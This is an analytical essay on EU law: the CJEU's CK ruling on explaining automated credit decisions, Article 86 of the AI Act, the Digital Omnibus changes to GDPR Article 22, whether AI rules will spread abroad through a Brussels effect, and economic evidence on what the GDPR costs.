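In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a consumer law blog post, the agency later disclosed a good score to her, so she had even less idea why the operator had refused her. An Austrian court found in a final decision that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, thought the agency had done enough, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice.

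On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* that Article 15 entitles a person to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. The court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles do, that without such an explanation she cannot use her rights under Article 22 to state her view and contest the decision.

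Handing over the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy this duty, because Article 12 requires information to be concise and intelligible, and most people would not understand a complex formula. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is in substance a counterfactual explanation. Halden's letter about income might therefore satisfy the duty, though sending the whole table would be safer.

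Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secret protection. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a controller that wants to withhold information on this ground must now give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret.

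The ruling supports those who said that the right to explanation exists. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were correct that Article 22 does not list such a right and that a recital cannot add it, but the court found it in Article 15, which they had read as covering only how the system works in general. The right entitles people to reasons that a layperson can follow, and neither side saw much value in a right to source code.

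The right is certain only for solely automated decisions, so a lender whose staff really weigh each case may owe the applicant much less. The court also assumed that a firm can state the principles its system applied. Halden can do this because its system uses four factors. If it used a neural network with 2,000, it would need approximation methods, which can rank the same factors differently, and the applicant could not tell whether her explanation was accurate. The doubt that Edwards and Veale raised still applies. The Vienna court referred CK's case in February 2022 and got its answer three years later, in a dispute over €10 a month. Few people will pursue a case for that long, although agencies may now give better explanations to customers who never sue.

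### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates an explicit right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

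The right in Article 86 applies even when a decision is not solely automated. If a Halden officer considers the file and then follows the score, the GDPR may not entitle the applicant to an explanation, but Article 86 does. It is narrower in other ways. It covers only uses on the Act's list, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not of car insurance. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling it matters mainly for decisions in which people take a real part.

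It is not entirely clear when the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act takes effect. The Act set a date of 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Omnibus postponed certain duties for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Those duties are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right probably took effect in August 2026 as planned. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is also in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that, until that rule applies, applicants have no high-risk system to ask about.

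### The Omnibus and Article 22

The Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a conditional permission, under which a significant decision could rest solely on automated processing if one of the same three exceptions applied. This alone changes little, since the same decisions would be lawful as before. The change to the contract exception matters more, because a firm could rely on that exception even if a human could have taken the decision. Today, a small lender with 30 applications a day can hardly claim that it needs a machine to refuse them, because its staff could read them all. Under the Commission's wording, that would no longer prevent the lender from relying on the exception.

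The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in their joint opinion of February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted the law to keep a prohibition in principle and to clarify when automation is necessary for a contract. They also wanted it to state explicitly that individuals can invoke Article 22 themselves, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Their concern about the wording was reasonable even where the substance stays the same, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

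An early draft from the member states dropped the Commission's proposed change, as the digital rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus*. The change came back in April in a milder form. The presidency's note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions and still frames it as a right. The draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restores the words "right not to be subject" and keeps human intervention and the right to contest. But its recital 38 adopts the Commission's position on contracts, that a firm is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the firm should use the least intrusive one.

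The mandate of 21 October probably keeps this compromise. Rijo describes late changes on trade secrets and the burden on small companies, but the agreement otherwise matches the early October draft on data protection, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. If the compromise survives, the regulators would get their prohibition and the Commission would get most of what it wanted on contracts. Halden could automate its refusals without showing that its staff could not cope, and a refused applicant could still insist that a human look at her case.

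## The GDPR as a model for AI law in Europe and abroad

Halden and Marlow have to follow the GDPR whether or not it is a good law. A separate argument holds that it is good enough to copy: lawmakers should regulate AI much as the EU regulated personal data, and other countries will then follow the EU again. It has four premises:

1. The GDPR spread well beyond the EU.
2. The conditions that made it spread also hold for rules on AI.
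3. Its tools suit the risks of AI.
4. Its benefits outweigh its costs.

The argument depends on all four, because if AI rules modelled on the GDPR spread easily but protected people badly, other countries would copy the EU's mistakes.

### What von der Leyen and Jourová said

Days before she became President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen presented the GDPR as a model for AI law, but she did not say which parts of it she wanted to copy. In her *Speech by President-elect von der Leyen in the European Parliament Plenary* (2019), she said that with the GDPR "we set the pattern for the world" and that Europe had to "do the same with artificial intelligence".

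Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner who had led the GDPR negotiations, was more cautious. In an April 2019 talk in Washington, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *EU-US Digital Cooperation* (2019), she offered the GDPR as "inspiration" for an American privacy law. She especially recommended its generality, because nobody can predict how technology will change and a law must be "future proof". On AI, she wanted to start with ethical principles and keep working with industry. When an audience member asked whether Europe would need a "GDPR-style" regime for AI, she did not endorse one. She predicted that in five years the EU would have to regulate wherever its voluntary standards were failing, perhaps on algorithmic transparency and product safety. Almost five years later, in March 2024, the Parliament adopted the AI Act, which is largely a product safety law.

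In January 2020, the *Joint Statement by European Commission Vice-President Jourová and EU Commissioner Reynders* said that data protection rules would be "a foundation and inspiration" for initiatives in AI, health and mobility. This is closer to von der Leyen's position, but it could mean only that AI projects should respect data protection. In 2023, while the AI Act was being negotiated, Jourová told the Financial Times that there should be no "paranoia" in assessing AI's risks, according to PYMNTS's *EU Official*.

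Jourová spoke most directly about exporting AI rules in a May 2026 podcast, IE Insights' *Věra Jourová on Digital Power and Europe's Global Role* (2026), where she hoped that the AI Act, rather than the GDPR, "might serve as a global inspiration". She also said she had often asked her experts whether the GDPR had to be so strict with small companies, and they had answered that a small company can do great harm too. She now favours "very radical simplification" and in some cases deregulation, though she called American demands that the EU stop enforcing its digital laws shameful.

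### How the GDPR spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de jure when other states copy the rules and de facto when firms apply them worldwide. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) calls the GDPR the most celebrated digital example. The GDPR inspired California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's data protection law, and companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets.

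Laws modelled on the GDPR often follow it only loosely. California doesn't require businesses to have a legal basis for processing personal data, and it lets them sell people's data until those people opt out. Brazil adopted more of the GDPR's structure, including a list of legal bases and a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed, but in 2019 its president vetoed a requirement that a human carry out the review.

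California came closer to the GDPR with its rules on automated decisions, which it completed in September 2025. Businesses must follow them from January 2027. The rules cover important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing, that software makes without real human involvement. Their test for real involvement, which includes the authority to change the result, is nearly the same as the one the Article 29 Working Party set in 2018. But an employer in the EU may automate these decisions only if one of Article 22's exceptions applies. An employer in California may automate them unless an applicant opts out, and it doesn't have to offer an opt-out if applicants can appeal to a human.

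The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since moved away from it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a lender may rely on legitimate interest to refuse loans automatically, as long as it tells applicants about the decision, hears their objections and offers human review on request. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

Critics object that countries copied the GDPR under pressure. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to another country only if the Commission has decided that the country's law protects the data adequately. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (ITIF, January 2026) calls this "regulatory imperialism". ITIF is a Washington think tank that campaigns for light regulation of technology and is partly funded by large technology companies. The report's examples include Japan, which had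 to accept supplementary rules for data from the EU, and Kenya, which wrote a GDPR-style law with EU support and still had no adequacy decision.

The pressure is real, but ITIF overstates it. The Commission renewed the United Kingdom's adequacy decision in December 2025, even after the country had loosened its law. Countries also benefit from adequacy, which raised digital trade by up to 14% in a study that ITIF itself cites.

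ITIF makes a better point about enforcement. Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and imposed no fines, while Kenya's authority reported a 76% gap between its resources and what its strategic plan required. The GDPR's text has spread, but people in such countries may have gained little protection from it.

### Whether AI rules will spread the same way

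Bradford's theory sets five conditions for a Brussels effect:

- The EU market is so large that firms accept strict rules to stay in it.
- The EU has the expertise and the powers to write rules and enforce them.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is usually legal in other countries too.
- Firms cannot escape the rules by moving. An investor can shift money to another country, but consumers in the EU stay where they are.
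- Firms find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make separate versions (non-divisibility).

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) used these conditions to forecast the influence of the draft AI Act. They tentatively expected parts of the Act to have both a de facto and a de jure effect, above all among large American companies with high-risk systems. They estimated that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought an effect was likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Halden's model, for example, relies on European credit records, so a lender in Ohio would need a different one.

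Whether firms sell separate versions of their products inside and outside the EU depends mostly on cost. Suppose an American company has built hiring software that complies with the AI Act. Keeping a second, non-compliant version for other countries would cost it $3 million a year. If the compliant version's extra checks and record-keeping would reduce the company's profit outside the EU by $1 million a year, it will sell that version everywhere, but if the reduction would be $8 million, it will keep two versions.

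Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, agree that there will be a limited effect, but find that several of the conditions for it are only partly met. The AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but few for most other AI. Providers can't avoid the Act by moving abroad, because it applies wherever a system's output is used in the EU. But they can sometimes declare, without an authority's approval, that a system is not high-risk after all. Firms can also easily comply with a ban in the EU while selling the banned product elsewhere.

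Crum is more sceptical. The GDPR spread partly because a few internet platforms each ran a single global network. He argues that AI applications are more like plug-ins that customers can swap, and firms already adapt them to particular countries and devices. This is convincing for applications but less so for the models they run on. A developer that spends heavily on training a model is unlikely to train another one for Europe, so any testing and documentation that the EU requires will probably cover the model sold everywhere. The developer can still release a feature later in the EU or not at all.

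Crum also doubts that other countries can copy the AI Act, because so much of it consists of procedures and leaves the actual standards for later. Events have supported him. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which was a main reason the EU postponed the duties that depend on them. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to disclose AI interactions still took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties for AI built into products such as lifts and toys now start in August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU merely bought itself time. By contrast, Csernatoni (2025) had warned in *The EU's AI Power Play* that deregulation would damage the EU's credibility as a setter of norms.

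Because of the delay, nobody can yet test the central part of Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast, since a company has little reason to sell compliant high-risk systems worldwide before it has to sell them in Europe. The early evidence is thin. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites Thomson Reuters Foundation data on almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. But the article doesn't give the number of companies that mention the Act, and an American firm that sells AI in Europe must follow it there anyway. Showing a de facto effect would require data on what such firms do in other markets.

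Lawmakers abroad have borrowed selectively from the EU. According to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, American lawyers see the EU's influence in Colorado's AI law, and Brazil's AI bill adopts the EU's framework and adds further protections for rights, while China has largely developed its own approach. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU. The US government is now openly hostile to EU digital rules, which may deter some countries that trade with both from adopting similar ones.

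South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, shares several features with EU law. It covers foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and requires labels on AI-generated content. But it bans no uses of AI, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), far below the EU's maximum fines. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

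### Rights against controllers and duties for products

The EU did not model its AI law closely on the GDPR. The GDPR gives people rights against whoever uses their data, while the AI Act mainly sets rules for how companies make and sell products. Almada and Radu trace this to the EU's limited powers. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it relied mainly on its power to harmonise the single market, which it had long used for product safety.

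| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Use of personal data | AI systems and general-purpose models sold or used in the EU |
| Main duties fall on | Controller | Provider of the system or model |
| Effect of risk | Same principles for all, extra duties where risk is high | Bans, strict duties, disclosure duties or none, depending on the use |
| Rights of individuals | Access, erasure, objection, human review, compensation | Complaint and, for some decisions, explanation |
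| Check beforehand | Impact assessment | Conformity assessment by the provider, impact assessment by some users |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Enforced by | Data protection authorities | Market surveillance authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models |

In the AI Act, lawmakers kept the GDPR's reach beyond the EU, its turnover-based fines and its impact assessments, but dropped the requirement of a lawful basis and most individual rights. If Halden builds its own scoring model, it will have to manage the model's risks, test its data, keep logs and enable human oversight, and it can certify most of this itself. A refused applicant who suspects that Halden skipped the tests can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the AI Act gives her no claim to compensation, so she has to seek it under the GDPR or another law.

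The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers must document their models and publish certain information. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

One objection to using the GDPR as a model for AI law is that its tools depend on personal data. They would do nothing about an AI-controlled turbine that blacks out a town, and little about an AI system that helps someone make a weapon. Product safety law was made for dangers of this kind. For example, if a turbine controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing €50 million in damage, the expected loss is €5,000 a year, which an engineer can compare with the cost of a safety valve.

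Almada and Radu reply, in effect, that no one can put a comparable figure on violations of rights, such as a refusal that turns out to be discriminatory or many small intrusions that add up. They fear that companies will neglect whatever they cannot turn into a technical requirement, and that countries copying the AI Act will copy this weakness. They call this spread the "Brussels side effect". Their point about rights is persuasive, though inside the EU the GDPR fills part of the gap, which it would not do for a country that copied only the AI Act.

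The GDPR's generality, which Jourová praised in Washington, has also proved useful. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended use. ChatGPT has no single intended use, so lawmakers had to add a new chapter. The Italian authority could act against ChatGPT within four months of its release under the GDPR, which was adopted in 2016, though only on questions about personal data.

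### What the GDPR costs

The best evidence on costs comes from economists who compared firms or products before and after the GDPR took effect. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. They found that after the GDPR the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than they otherwise would have. From this they estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 20% on average, much as a tax would.

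*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studies 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. It also uses a model of the app market to calculate that the law lowers both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Google tightened its own rules for apps in late 2018, so the GDPR may not explain the whole decline.

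These losses are large, and they affect data, the main raw material of machine learning. But neither study estimates the value of privacy, and some of what they count as a loss is what the lawmakers wanted. If a torch app that collected people's locations left the store, its users lost the app but gained some privacy. Storing less data is also the aim of data minimisation. The GDPR's defenders don't have a good estimate of what the extra privacy is worth, and without one, neither they nor its critics can show whether the law's benefits outweigh the losses.

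ITIF goes further and blames GDPR-style laws for holding back poorer countries, but some of its evidence does not support this claim. It cites a study in which restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR applied only from May 2018, and South Africa's own data protection law took full effect even later. ITIF also treats the GDPR as requiring data to stay within a country's borders, when the GDPR instead sets conditions for sending data abroad. Its concern about small firms is better founded. A start-up in Nairobi that wants to serve Europeans must pay for much of the same legal work as a multinational, but has far less revenue to cover it.

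The cost figures do not apply directly to the AI Act. Anyone who handles personal data, from a dentist to a bank, bears the GDPR's costs, while the AI Act's heaviest duties fall on the providers of a small share of AI systems. But each of those providers may pay more, and a company that trains AI on personal data has to comply with both laws.
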